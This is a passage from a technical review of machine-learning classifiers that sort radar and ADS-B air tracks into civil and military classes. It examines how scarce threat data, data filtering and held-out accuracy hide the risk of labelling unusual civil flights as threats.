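# Air-track classifiers trained on plentiful civil data and scarce threat data

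## What air-track classifiers learn from, and where the data comes from

An air-track classifier is a program that sorts flying objects into classes such as airliner, helicopter, fighter, missile and drone. Its input is an air track, the sequence of estimated positions and velocities that a sensor system assigns to one object, often together with measurements of the radar echo itself. Air-defence crews use these programs to decide which objects on a crowded display need attention, and civil surveillance agencies use them for lower-stakes versions of the same task. Khawaja, Ezuma and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats*, found that nearly all modern methods use machine learning. Engineers fit a statistical model to tracks whose class they already know, so the model depends on which tracks they could collect. Tracks of ordinary civil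 flights are easy to obtain, but tracks of threat classes, meaning any class whose members a defender might engage, are few, secret or simulated.

### From echo to label

A pulse radar sends out a short burst of radio energy and records the echoes. An echo's delay gives the distance to the object, and the direction of the beam gives its bearing and, on a three-dimensional radar, its elevation. A change in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which the object approaches or recedes. Many echoes are clutter from hills, buildings, rain and birds, and Khawaja and colleagues note that clutter can have a radar cross-section thousands of times that of the aircraft. A filter removes echoes from stationary objects, and the processor declares a detection wherever the remaining signal exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the radar more likely to miss small aircraft.

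Tracking software then links the detections into a track, often with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the object's next position from its current position and velocity, then moves the estimate part of the way from that prediction toward the new detection. The speed and heading on the display are therefore estimates, and the smoothing that reduces noise also makes a sudden turn or dive appear smaller than it is for the first few detections.

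The classifier comes last, and its designers build it by cutting the track into windows, computing numbers called features for each window, and training a model that turns these features into a score for each class. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026), for instance, divides each trajectory of 1,000 time steps into 20 non-overlapping windows of 50.

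None of this requires the aircraft's cooperation, but identification friend or foe (IFF) does. A military transponder answers a coded question with a coded reply, and a correct reply marks a friend. The lack of a correct reply proves little, because the aircraft could be an enemy, an airliner, which has no military codes, or a friendly jet whose transponder has failed. Civil aviation has its own cooperative system, ADS-B, which broadcasts an aircraft's identity, satellite-derived position and velocity, but the crew can switch it off.

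Dästner (2021) describes a typical arrangement, in which each point of an ADS-B trajectory carries labels such as the aircraft type and a military flag, and a model learns to associate these labels with features of the aircraft's motion. The trained model then assigns labels to radar tracks that have none. This is efficient, but all the training labels come from cooperative aircraft, while classifiers are needed most for aircraft that do not cooperate.

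### Three kinds of evidence

Kinematic features describe an aircraft's motion, and the usual ones are speed, altitude, climb rate, turn rate (the change of heading per second) and acceleration. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* uses thirteen features: three components of velocity, three of acceleration, altitude, turn rate, range, radar cross-section and three angles that describe the geometry of an engagement. Several of these mean little alone. For example, a turn of 3 degrees a second is gentle for a light aircraft at 50 m/s, which needs about 2.6 m/s² of sideways acceleration, but hard for a jet at 250 m/s, which needs about 13 m/s².

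Performance limits distinguish aircraft classes only at the extremes. In figures that Khawaja and colleagues gathered from the internet, the top speed is 283 m/s for jet airliners, 736 m/s for fighters, 144 m/s for propeller aircraft and 93 m/s for helicopters. A track at 500 m/s is too fast for an airliner, but one at 230 m/s and 10 km altitude fits an airliner and a fighter equally well, and fighters spend much of their time at such speeds. The evidence is even weaker for small drones. Gong, Yan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar with Emphasis on Automatic Target Recognition* that birds leave similar tracks and that a classifier has to wait for a track to build up before it can classify it.

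Radar cross-section (RCS) is the apparent size of an object to a radar. Formally,

σ = 4πR² · |Eₛ|² / |Eᵢ|², in the limit of large R,

where R is the distance, Eᵢ the electric field that arrives at the aircraft and Eₛ the field that the aircraft scatters back. The result is an area. Gong and colleagues give about 100 m² for a jet and 0.1 m² for a small quadrotor. Since a radar's maximum range grows with the fourth root of σ, that thousandfold difference cuts the range by a factor of about 5.6, which leaves less track to classify.

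One RCS value per aircraft type is misleading, though, because RCS varies widely with viewing angle. At the shorter radar wavelengths, an aircraft is many wavelengths long, and its echo is roughly the sum of reflections from a few strong points, such as engine intakes and the edges of the wings and tail. These reflections travel slightly different distances, so they reinforce one another at some angles and cancel at others. For example, two equally strong points might be 10 m apart, side by side as the radar faces them, with a radar wavelength of 3 cm. Turning the pair by about 0.04 degrees changes the difference in round-trip distance by half a wavelength, which is enough to go from full reinforcement to full cancellation. RCS also depends on frequency, polarization and surface material. Khawaja and colleagues list, among the conditions for accurate classification, a scattered signal that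 does not depend on frequency, viewing angle or polarization, but they also say that RCS depends on all three. A classifier can still use the spread of RCS values over many observations, but its training examples then have to cover many angles.

A radar with a wide bandwidth B can separate points c/2B apart along the line of sight, where c is the speed of light. It records a range profile, which shows how strongly the aircraft reflects at each point along that line. The drone radar that Gong and colleagues built has a bandwidth of 12.5 MHz, which gives range cells 12 m deep, so a 70 m airliner flying nose-on to it would fill about six cells. At 150 MHz, the cells would be 1 m deep and the airliner would fill 70. Range profiles also change with angle, because the whole fuselage fits within a few cells when seen from the side.

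Micro-Doppler comes from moving parts. An object that approaches at speed v raises the frequency of its echo by 2v/λ, where λ is the radar wavelength; the factor of 2 arises because the motion shortens both the outward and the return path. Rotors, propellers and flapping wings move relative to the body and add further shifts, and these are the micro-Doppler. Khawaja and colleagues show a simulated helicopter with four blades of 7 m that turn four times a second in the beam of a 6 GHz radar. The blade tip moves at 2π × 7 × 4 ≈ 176 m/s, and the wavelength is 5 cm. When the tip heads straight for the radar, the shift is

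2 × 176 / 0.05 ≈ 7,000 Hz,

and half a turn later it is −7,000 Hz. The radar in the simulation stands 45 degrees below the helicopter, which for a level rotor brings the figure down to about 5,000 Hz. The helicopter's own flight at 75 m/s contributes at most 3,000 Hz, and steadily. Against that steady line each blade tip traces a sine wave, and an analyst can work out the number of blades and the rotation rate from the pattern.

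Micro-Doppler is far more specific than speed or size, but the radar has to hold its beam on the target long enough to record it. Gong and colleagues compared radars that dwelt on quadrotors for different periods. At 2.7 milliseconds the radar barely detected any micro-Doppler, and at 89 milliseconds it recorded only a weak signal, about a tenth as strong as the echo from the body, so the useful dwell lies between the two. Long dwells also slow the updates from which the tracker builds kinematic features, so a radar designer has to trade some of one kind of evidence for more of the other. Many recordings contain no usable micro-Doppler.

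### What data exists

ADS-B carries only kinematics. A receiver on a roof logs identity, position and velocity for every equipped aircraft in range, and networks of such receivers accumulate flights by the million, already labelled. They record no echo. Anyone who wants RCS, range profiles or micro-Doppler needs a radar, and a radar recording has no labels until someone matches it to a cooperative source. In rough terms the open supply looks like this:

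| Kind of flight | Amount openly available | Real or simulated | Sensor or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary civil | Millions of flights as tracks; far fewer radar signatures | Real | ADS-B for tracks, radar for signatures |
| Unusual civil | Few, scattered through the same logs and seldom marked as unusual | Real | ADS-B if the aircraft broadcasts, otherwise radar |
| Friendly military | Some tracks; most signatures restricted | Real, with simulated additions | ADS-B with a military flag, military radar |
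| Threat: combat aircraft and missiles | Very little | Mostly simulated | Flight simulators for tracks, electromagnetic computation for signatures |
| Threat: small drones | Moderate, and mainly commercial models | Mostly real | Radar, including indoor test chambers |

The last row is a partial exception to the scarcity. Khawaja and colleagues describe RCS measurements of six drone types, taken in an indoor chamber at 15 and 25 GHz, which researchers used to compare fifteen classification algorithms. All six were commercial models, including the DJI Phantom 4 Pro and the DJI Mavic Pro. They stand in for a threat class because a laboratory can buy them. A purpose-built attack drone with a different shape and engine may have little in common with them.

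Secrecy is the most obvious reason the remaining threat data is scarce. In *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*, a paper about military AI in general, Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024) at TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, attribute the scarcity of historical and threat data to restrictions on sensitive material. They add that signatures change with technology and doctrine, so even a large collection might not represent the next mission. Gong and colleagues note that many technical details of radar target recognition are also not public. Published classifiers may therefore not be typical of those in service.

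The scarcity of threat data makes the problem worse. Hostile aircraft seldom fly where a defender can take time to record them, and no adversary will fly a bomber around a radar so that it can be measured from every angle. Cost limits data collection even when the aircraft's operator cooperates. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images of the ground, reports that measured radar data is considerably more expensive to acquire than optical images.

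Engineers fill the gap with computed signatures. A fact sheet from Canada's defence research agency, *Non-Cooperative Target Recognition (NCTR)*, describes a practical future classifier as having a database of synthetic signatures, which software computes from three-dimensional models of each aircraft. *Non-Cooperative Target Recognition by Means of Singular Value Decomposition* takes this approach, using simulated range profiles as the reference database and measured ones as the test. The results depend on the quality of the models. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), which deals with ground vehicles, notes that a vehicle in the field may differ significantly from the model used in training. This problem is surely worse for a hostile aircraft that engineers know mainly from photographs.

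A designer can always give each class the same number of examples, but the civil and threat examples may still differ in origin, variety and realism. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* uses 500 trajectories for each of its eight classes, which include bombers and airliners. No network of receivers would record equal numbers of each.

### How engineers score a classifier

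Suppose a team has 10,000 labelled tracks. It might fit the model on 8,000 of them, the training set. It might use another 1,000, the validation set, to choose settings such as how many seconds a window should last or how high the fighter score must be before the program answers "fighter". The last 1,000 are the test set, which the team does not use until those choices are final. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples set aside from the same data collection that supplied the training examples.

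If the team randomly assigns windows of tracks, rather than whole flights, to the training and test sets, pieces of one flight land in both, and the model can score well by matching a piece to its neighbour. Splitting by flight prevents this, but the same airframe, airport or simulator can still appear in both sets.

A confusion matrix sorts the answers by true class. Here is an invented one for a test set of 900 civil and 100 threat tracks:

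| True class | Answer: civil | Answer: threat |
|---|---|---|
| Civil (900) | 882 | 18 |
| Threat (100) | 10 | 90 |

The accuracy is 972 out of 1,000, or 97.2 per cent. Recall, the share of a class that the classifier finds, is 90 out of 100 for threats, or 90 per cent. Precision, the share of its threat answers that are right, is 90 out of 108, or 83 per cent, and would fall if threats were rarer than one track in ten. The false threat rate, the share of civil tracks that the classifier puts in a threat class, is 18 out of 900, or 2 per cent. A defender who fears missing a missile will look at recall first, but the false threat rate matters most to the people aboard civil aircraft. The matrix has no separate row for unusual civil flights, and the accuracy would still be 97.2 per cent if all five survey flights in the test set were among the 18 errors.

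Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. It occurs when a model fitted to smooth ADS-B tracks is run on noisy radar tracks, or when a new type of drone appears after training. A change of terrain can also cause it. Khawaja and colleagues say that a radar that works in open country needs calibration and training before it operates in a city. Held-out accuracy cannot measure the effect of these shifts, because the test examples come from the same collection as the training examples. Heslinga and colleagues add that AI models are known to learn shortcuts, which typically fail on data from another domain. These shortcuts raise held-out accuracy because they still work within the original collection.

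### Unusual civil flights

The shift that matters most here needs no new sensor and no new enemy. An unusual civil flight is a harmless flight whose motion or radar signature is rare among civil flights. Some common kinds:

- An emergency descent, in which an airliner that has lost cabin pressure drops from cruising altitude far faster than in a normal approach.
- An aerobatic flight, with hard turns and quick changes of height that resemble air combat.
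- A survey pattern of long parallel lines with a reversal at each end, much like the path of a reconnaissance drone.
- A crop-spraying flight, very low and with a tight turn at the edge of every field.
- A police or rescue helicopter that circles or hovers over one spot.
- A retired military jet in private hands, which has a civil registration and the echo of a warplane.

How rare a type of flight is depends on the place and on the data set. Crop-spraying is routine over farmland in season, but a training set of airline flights contains none of it.

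Surveillance software may already flag some of these flights. The method Dästner describes may count a track as an anomaly if it matches no established route, and a survey aircraft doesn't follow one. An anomaly only prompts a closer look, but a classifier with a fixed list of classes and no "unknown" option must assign the survey aircraft to one of the listed classes. If none of its civil examples move that way, a threat class may fit best.

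An object's class also doesn't establish its intent. A hijacked airliner is still an airliner, and a commercial drone may be filming a wedding or carrying a grenade. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* gives each object a class that stays fixed and a second label, attacking or non-attacking, that may change along the trajectory. Many classifiers give only the class, so any inference that a "fighter" is hostile comes from the operator.

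The published cases bear on two questions. The first is which harmless flights a classifier labels as threats when its threat examples are few or artificial and its civil examples are nearly all routine. The second is why testing doesn't reveal this bias.

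## Classi-Fly: civil and military aircraft learned from public tracking data

Classi-Fly is a program that sorts aircraft into eight civil and military categories by how they fly. Researchers at the University of Oxford and at armasuisse Science and Technology, the research agency of the Swiss Armed Forces, published it in 2019 and revised it a year later. All its tracks, including those of fighters, are real and come from one network of receivers. Since none are simulated, any distortion in the military classes has to come from which aircraft and flights get into a public collection.

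Strohmeier, Smith and colleagues (2020) developed *Classi-Fly* to categorize aircraft that no public registry lists, about 15 per cent of all aircraft with transponders by an earlier estimate. Analysts who follow government and military flights from open sources need to know what kind of aircraft they are watching. Because a crew can change its call sign at will, the team ignored call signs and all other identifying messages. They used only the aircraft's motion, though the positions still come from its own broadcasts.

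### Eight categories and their labels

The tracks come from the OpenSky Network, a non-profit association whose volunteers run ADS-B receivers, most densely in Europe and the United States. Each aircraft broadcasts a 24-bit address that its pilot cannot easily change, so anyone can collect one airframe's flights over months. To label the aircraft, the team looked up their addresses in the US civil registry, crowdsourced databases and plane spotters' lists, which together covered 2,180,803 aircraft. They then assigned each aircraft a category based on its model and operator.

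Classi-Fly started from the 87,000 aircraft that OpenSky recorded in January 2018, with a target of 1,000 aircraft per category and a limit of 50 flights per aircraft. Airliners and business jets were plentiful enough to sample at random. For the four military categories and police surveillance aircraft, the team used every aircraft it could identify.

| Category | Typical aircraft | Aircraft | Flights | Flights per aircraft | Most aircraft that could have 30 flights |
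|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Airbus A320, Boeing 737 | 1,000 | 48,590 | 48.6 | 1,000 |
| Business jet | Gulfstream, Learjet | 1,000 | 36,119 | 36.1 | 1,000 |
| Small utility aircraft | Cessna 172 and 182 | 440 | 16,071 | 36.5 | 440 |
| Civil surveillance | Police aircraft, often a Cessna 182 | 403 | 15,384 | 38.2 | 403 |
| Fighter | Eurofighter, Tornado, F-15, F-16 | 921 | 6,918 | 7.5 | 230 |
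| Tanker | KC-135 | 402 | 7,657 | 19.0 | 255 |
| Trainer | T-38, PC-21 | 1,080 | 23,778 | 22.0 | 792 |
| Military transport | C-17 | 768 | 27,808 | 36.2 | 768 |
| All | | 6,014 | 182,325 | 30.3 | |

The last two columns are calculated from the published counts. The collection has almost as many fighters as airliners, but airliners account for seven times as many flights and nearly seventeen times as many recorded positions.

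Registry labels contain errors because aircraft change hands and volunteers make mistakes. The team could not check all 6,014 by hand, but it did inspect the tracks of the small utility aircraft. Many police surveillance aircraft are ordinary Cessnas with extra equipment, so the registry entry does not separate the two categories. Inspecting the tracks makes the labels cleaner but the test easier. If an inspector decides from the circles in a track that a Cessna belongs to the police, a classifier that also relies on circles will match the inspector's label. A harmless Cessna that circled to take photographs may have been labeled as surveillance or left out of the collection, and the civil examples would then lack that kind of flying.

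### From fifty flights to 120 numbers

Classi-Fly uses twelve features to describe each aircraft rather than each flight. Two are the duration of each flight and the size of the box on the map that would enclose it. The other ten come from the states, which are the timed reports that make up a track. They are altitude, heading, two horizontal components of velocity, vertical rate and turn rate, plus the acceleration for each of these except altitude and heading.

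The program divides the range of each of these 12 quantities into ten bins, rather than averaging it, and records what share of the aircraft's flights or states falls into each bin. This gives 120 numbers per aircraft. The team set the bin edges so that each bin held a tenth of the values from a separate random sample of 9,880 aircraft from 2017, with more than 200,000 flights. A typical aircraft would therefore have about 10 per cent of its states in every bin. A fighter might have 40 per cent of its states in the bin for the fastest turns, while an airliner might have nearly all of its states in the bins for little or no turning.

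Ordinary traffic determines the bin edges, so the outermost bins are very wide. The lowest bin for vertical rate holds every descent as steep as the steepest tenth of normal states, so a brisk approach, an emergency descent and a fighter's dive all fall into it. The team also tried finer bins. Accuracy rose from 84 per cent with five bins to 87 per cent with ten, and levelled off at 87.8 per cent with forty. This is weak evidence that fine bins are useless for rare manoeuvres, because the test used ordinary aircraft, which seldom perform them.

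The sample also seems to have long gaps between recorded states. Its flights last 4,669 seconds on average and contain 153 states, or one every 31 seconds. An aircraft turning at 3 degrees a second changes its heading by more than 90 degrees in that time. If the training tracks had similar gaps, the turn and acceleration features are half-minute averages, which hide most of the difference between a hard turn and a long one.

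To find out how much each feature tells about the category, Strohmeier and colleagues computed its relative mutual information,

RMI = (H(category) − H(category | feature)) / H(category),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A value of 0 means that the feature says nothing about the category, and a value of 1 that it settles the matter. Averaged over the bins, the best feature was one of the horizontal velocities, at 16.6 per cent. The acceleration of the heading reached 16.1 per cent, altitude 11.8 and heading only 8.7. No single number comes close to identifying a fighter, so the classifier has to combine many weak clues, and weak clues need a lot of flying before they add up.

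### The scores

For the final comparison, the team kept only aircraft with at least 30 recorded flights, and reported 3,519 of them. It trained on 80 per cent of these aircraft and tested on the rest. Each aircraft is a single example, so none can appear in both the training and test sets, though two tankers from the same squadron can still be split between them.

| Classifier | How it decides | Held-out accuracy |
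|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Vote among several hundred decision trees | 86.7% |
| Support vector machine | Boundaries that separate each category from the rest | 85.3% |
| K-nearest neighbours | Comparison with the four most similar training aircraft | 84.2% |
| Decision tree | One sequence of yes-or-no questions | 71.4% |

The baseline, a naive Bayes classifier that treats the 120 numbers as independent, reached 60.1 per cent. It predicted "business jet" or "airliner" too often because those two categories dominated the training set.

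The paper's abstract gives a higher accuracy, over 88 per cent. That figure comes from a separate experiment in which the team varied the minimum number of flights per aircraft and retrained the support vector machine each time. With no minimum, it classified 61 per cent of aircraft correctly. Accuracy passed 80 per cent with a minimum of 5 flights and 85 per cent with 30, and reached 88.1 per cent with 50. Since 50 was also the maximum, the highest accuracy applies only to aircraft with all 50 flights.

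Some of the 27-point gain surely comes from watching each aircraft for longer. But raising the minimum number of flights also removes aircraft with few recorded flights from both the training and test sets, and those aircraft are not a random selection. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from better evidence and how much from losing the difficult aircraft. A cleaner experiment would keep the same aircraft and hide some of their flights.

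### How many fighters remained

Flight counts in the table of categories indicate which aircraft the 30-flight minimum filtered out. The 921 fighters have 6,918 flights in total, enough for at most 230 of them to have 30 flights each and pass the filter. The real number must be lower, because some fighters have more than 30 flights and the rest have at least a few. Nearly all of the 1,000 airliners could pass, since they average 48.6 flights each, with a maximum of 50.

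With 230 fighters in the final set, a fifth of them, about 46, would be in the test portion. But of the 714 aircraft in each confusion matrix that Strohmeier and colleagues published, about 190 are airliners, 202 are business jets, and only about nine are fighters. The ratio of fighters to airliners has therefore fallen from almost one to one to about one to twenty. Nine fighters in the test portion implies some 45 in the whole set, or one in twenty of the fighters that the team had collected.

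The three better classifiers each recognized six or seven of the nine fighters. One fighter more or less changes recall by 11 percentage points, so the test gives only a very rough estimate of it. The fighters also have almost no effect on overall accuracy. If the random forest had never labelled any aircraft a fighter, it would have lost at most seven correct classifications and still scored above 85 per cent.

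Classi-Fly correctly reports 921 fighters, but its accuracy figure rests on about nine. The filter was sensible, since a handful of flights gives a poor estimate of 120 shares, and Classi-Fly describes 30 flights as a compromise between accuracy and the size of the data set. However, the number of recorded flights depends on the category. Airliners fly every day with their transponders on, while fighters fly less and few carry ADS-B equipment. Any rule that requires plenty of data per aircraft, even a routine data-cleaning step, will therefore favour civil aircraft.

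### One track instead of thirty flights

An air-defence operator has a single track, perhaps a few minutes long, rather than thirty flights, and has to decide before the track ends. The published Classi-Fly experiment closest to this situation set no minimum number of flights, and its accuracy was 61 per cent. That experiment was still easier than the operator's task, because most aircraft in it had more than one flight.

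Collecting thirty flights of one aircraft also requires knowing that they belong to the same aircraft. Classi-Fly uses the broadcast address to link them. An aircraft with its transponder off broadcasts no address, and a radar cannot link its unidentified track to one from a week earlier. When the address is available, the operator can usually look up the aircraft in a registry and has less need for a classifier. The method is therefore best suited to armasuisse's intended use, filling gaps in a database without time pressure.

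Strohmeier and colleagues suggest a more urgent use, which is telling airliners from threats. They say this could have made a difference in January 2020, when Iranian air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 by mistake. But that aircraft had been in the air for only minutes, so the air defences had a single short track to judge. The tests of Classi-Fly don't measure how well it would do with so little data.

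The averaging matters even more for an unusual civil flight. Suppose an airliner makes a five-minute emergency descent. Thirty flights of average length total about 39 hours, so the descent makes up 0.2 per cent of the states. The 120 numbers barely change, and the program still classifies the aircraft as an airliner. The descent makes up 6.4 per cent of the states in that one flight, and 100 per cent in a radar track that begins when the descent does.

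The accuracy measured on aircraft histories therefore doesn't show whether the classifier would put the descent in a military category. The 48,590 airline flights may well include a few emergency descents, but each would have little effect on the history of an otherwise ordinary aircraft. Using thirty flights makes the program robust to a single strange one, and a defender who applied it to only one flight would lose that protection.

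### Business jets and military transports

Most of the errors in the test were between categories that a defender would want to tell apart. The random forest recognized 167 of the 202 business jets. It classified the other 35 as military transports (13), surveillance aircraft (10), small utility aircraft (7) and airliners (5). The support vector machine also mistook 13 business jets for military transports, and the nearest-neighbour method mistook 15. Each of the three classifiers also labelled seven or eight military transports as business jets.

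Whether these errors count as false threats depends on the defender. If the defender might engage a military transport, the random forest has a false threat rate of 6.4 per cent for business jets, in a test where every aircraft had at least thirty flights of data. It classified none of the business jets as fighters. This is only partly reassuring, because a classifier trained on some 36 fighters and more than 700 business jets is unlikely to label a doubtful case a fighter.

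More data might not remove the confusion with transports. Strohmeier and colleagues attribute it partly to the small number of transports and partly to the way they fly, on one-off or irregular routes between special-purpose airports. Business jets fly in much the same way. The categories also depend more on operator and use than on airframe, so motion can't always distinguish them. The team points out that the same Gulfstream G550 may carry executives, holidaymakers or goods for the military.

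### Who is missing from the military classes

Classi-Fly's fighter class is narrower than what an air-defence crew would call a fighter, because the collection includes only aircraft that broadcast, and Strohmeier and colleagues say that relatively few fighters have the equipment to do so. Most of those that do are Eurofighters, Tornados, F-15s and F-16s. The tankers are mainly American KC-135s and the transports mainly American C-17s. Aircraft registered in the United States make up 48.5 per cent of the collection, followed by Germany with 13.6 per cent and China with 4.8 per cent. Russia is not among the top eight countries.

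For a Swiss or NATO defender, the military categories consist largely of friendly aircraft. A Russian fighter might fly enough like an F-16 for the classifier to recognize it, because both have similar physical limits. But nobody tested this, and the team warns that flight patterns may differ between regions and military institutions.

Like the fleets, the recorded flights are a selective sample. Crews on combat missions have good reason to switch off their transponders, so the data covers flights whose crews did not mind being seen, such as training, transfers between bases and exercises in shared airspace. The classifier therefore learns how fighters fly in peacetime under air traffic control. A low-altitude attack, or a long patrol flown slowly to save fuel, may look quite different. The eight categories also include no bombers, missiles or drones. Strohmeier and colleagues hope to add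 drones once more of them carry transponders, but this will help with delivery drones and hardly at all with hostile ones.

This bias gives civil flights some protection. A classifier trained on only a few, routine military flights will tend to label aircraft as civil, so it is more likely to miss a threat than to mistake a civil flight for one. But this protection is an unintended effect of the training set, and an engineer who corrects the imbalance to catch more fighters will remove it.

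### Aircraft that no registry lists

The team also ran the random forest on 1,066 aircraft with no entry in any database. The classifier abstained when no category received at least half of the votes, which happened for 509 aircraft (47.7 per cent). It classified the other 557 as 316 airliners, 116 business jets, 74 surveillance aircraft, 49 small utility aircraft and 2 trainers.

Later records showed that 305 of the 316 aircraft classified as airliners were airliners, most of them new deliveries, and that the other 11 were large business jets. That is an impressive result on aircraft that nobody had picked for the purpose, but airliners are the easiest category. The team could not verify its other classifications in the same way. Its main example is an aircraft over Croatia that flew in circles on seven flights, for which 91 per cent of the votes were for surveillance. Strohmeier and colleagues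 conclude that the method works across countries, but one unconfirmed aircraft is weak evidence for this, since traffic reporters and aerial photographers also fly in circles.

The program found no fighters, tankers or military transports. This is odd, because the team lists military secrecy first among the reasons an aircraft might be missing from public records. Perhaps the sample contained none, or perhaps unfamiliar military aircraft are among the 509 that the program left unclassified. In the second case, abstaining worked as it should for a civil analyst but would be of limited use to a defender, who would have to investigate half of the unknown aircraft.

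### Capping and copying

A common remedy for unequal class sizes is to discard examples from the larger classes. *Machine Learning Support for Radar-Based Surveillance Systems* (Dästner, 2021) tried this on commercial ADS-B data, using only speed, altitude and rate of climb because radar can also measure these. Seven types of aircraft overlapped too much, so Dästner merged them into four broader classes, with business jets and airliners together as "jets", and limited each class to 25,000 samples. Military transports still had fewer than that. Capping the classes adds no military examples, and each civil sample discarded makes it slightly less likely that rare civil flights stay in the data.

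Merging business jets with airliners avoids confusing the two by no longer distinguishing them. Both can still be confused with military transports, which fly at similar speeds and altitudes.

A second experiment used the military flag in the ADS-B data as its label. The flagged share varied from day to day between about 1 and 3 per cent. This time Dästner oversampled instead, repeating the few military examples many times in the training set. The best number of copies depended on which part of the data was used for testing, which suggests that there were too few military examples for those in the training set to represent those in the test set. After Dästner added a map of where military aircraft are usually active, the results became more stable, and the classifier labelled between 60 and 70 per cent of each class correctly.

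That leaves 30 to 40 per cent of civil samples with a military label. The gap between this result and Classi-Fly's 86.7 per cent is weak evidence of which team built the better program, because the inputs were so different. Classi-Fly had thirty or more flights per aircraft and 120 numbers, while the other classifier had only a few quantities that a radar could supply in real time. The weaker score is probably the better guide to what a defender could expect from motion alone.

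The activity map makes location part of the evidence, so a survey aircraft working near a military training area looks more likely to be military even before it makes a turn. This helps with most traffic, since most aircraft in such areas are military, but it raises the risk of misclassifying civil flights that are there for an unusual reason.

### Newer data

More recent open classifiers of this kind are hard to find, and the past two years have mainly brought better tracking data. *FlowATC* (2026), which predicts trajectories rather than classifying aircraft, uses a free feed queried every two seconds within 60 nautical miles of San Francisco Bay. Sampling that often shows a hard turn clearly, whereas the half-minute gaps in the Classi-Fly sample would have blurred it. The mix of aircraft is still familiar, with large commercial aircraft at 41.8 per cent, light general aviation at 32.1,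 heavy airliners at 10.8 and lighter traffic making up the rest.

Coverage over the oceans has also improved. *OpenSky Report 2025* (2025) describes 720,415 position reports that aircraft sent by satellite through ADS-C, a related system, from areas where volunteers cannot put receivers. They come from about 2,600 aircraft, nearly all long-haul jets such as the Boeing 777 and the Airbus A350, with a few business jets. A classifier trained today could learn civil flight in finer detail and over more of the world than Classi-Fly did, but its fighter data would still come only from aircraft whose crews left the transponder on.

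## Two US government prototypes: naval identification and border air surveillance

A defender with few threat tracks can instead train a model on commercial flights and flag any track that doesn't match for closer inspection. A group at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, built a prototype on this principle for the US Navy. For US Customs and Border Protection's Air and Marine Operations Center, which looks for smugglers' aircraft, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton instead trained models on the center's records of past suspicious flights.

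### Fifteen numbers per track

The Navy calls this task combat identification. *Big Data and Deep Analytics Applied to the Common Tactical Air Picture*, by Zhao, Kendall and Johnson, defines it as sorting airborne objects into friendly, hostile and neutral. The group hoped to use open ADS-B data to rule out commercial flights.

Salcido, Kendall and Zhao (2017), in *Analysis of Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Data*, began with one-minute snapshots from ADS-B Exchange, an unfiltered public feed. They applied lexical link analysis, a text-mining method that finds descriptions that tend to occur together. Because the method works on words, the team turned measurements into phrases such as "average altitude below 9,190 feet". In an hour of data with over 7,000 aircraft, the program linked that phrase to "average speed below 134.7 mph". The team took the link as a sign that the data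 made sense, because low aircraft tend to be slow.

Aircraft with an average altitude above roughly 39,600 feet also stood out. Many business jets cruise at that height every day, but Salcido and colleagues thought aircraft flying there could be suspicious because few planes fly so high.

Two years later, *Demonstrating a Tactical Server Concept Leveraging Big Data, Deep Analytics, Machine Learning* (Zhao, 2019) described each track with fifteen features: average altitude, average speed, duration, and the average and total change in altitude, speed and heading, with each change computed both with and without its sign. The program calculates all of them from the start of the track to the present.

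Signed and unsigned heading change measure different things. A survey aircraft that makes ten reversals, alternately left and right, has a signed heading change near zero and an unsigned one of 1,800 degrees. Both values are large for an aircraft that circles in one direction and usually small for an airliner flying between two cities.

### How Soar adjusts its rules

The group's preferred learning program was Soar, a rule-based system first developed in the early 1980s, according to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022). Link analysis supplied the initial rules, and Soar's reinforcement learning module, Soar-RL, adjusted each rule's weight.

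Zhao, Mooren and Derbinsky, in *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Large-Scale Cognitive Reasoning*, show the adjustment on a small invented problem. Every rule has a numerical preference for each possible answer. Soar adds up the preferences of the rules that apply and normally gives the answer with the highest total. A teacher who knows the truth then returns a reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. With future rewards set to zero, as in their example, the update is

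new total = old total + 0.3 × (reward − old total),

and the program divides the change equally among the rules involved. Suppose three rules favour "non-hostile" with preferences of 0.9999, 0.8 and 0.99999, which add up to 2.79989. The answer is correct, so the total changes by 0.3 × (1 − 2.79989), or about −0.54, and each rule loses 0.18. It looks odd that a correct answer lowers the preferences, but the total is a prediction of the reward, and 2.8 was too high a prediction.

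The team tried this on eight invented tracks, three of them hostile. Before training, the program called every track non-hostile and was right 62.5 per cent of the time. After a hundred passes through the tracks, it classified all eight correctly. Because the team trained and tested on the same tracks, this shows only that the rules can fit those eight cases.

The invented answers also label an aircraft hostile if it doesn't reply in Mode 4, an encrypted military IFF code, unless it is both high and outside a marked area. An airliner on approach is low and cannot reply, so it would count as hostile. The team says these are not real identification rules.

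### Ranking 340,000 tracks

The ADS-B experiment was far larger. Zhao trained six methods on 1.3 million tracks from 10 to 13 June 2016 and tested them on 340,000 tracks from 14 June. Airlines repeat much of their schedule from day to day, so the test day probably contained many near-copies of flights in the training set.

Each method ranked the test tracks by how much they looked like commercial flights. Zhao then split the ranking in half and counted the commercial flights in each half. The last column here is calculated from those counts.

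| Method | Commercial share, upper half | Commercial share, lower half | Share of all non-commercial tracks that fell in the lower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.44% | 96.59% | 86% |
| Decision tree | 99.32% | 96.71% | 83% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 99.32% | 96.71% | 83% |
| Random forest | 99.27% | 96.77% | 82% |
| Soar-RL | 99.23% | 96.81% | 81% |
| Naive Bayes | 99.03% | 97.02% | 75% |

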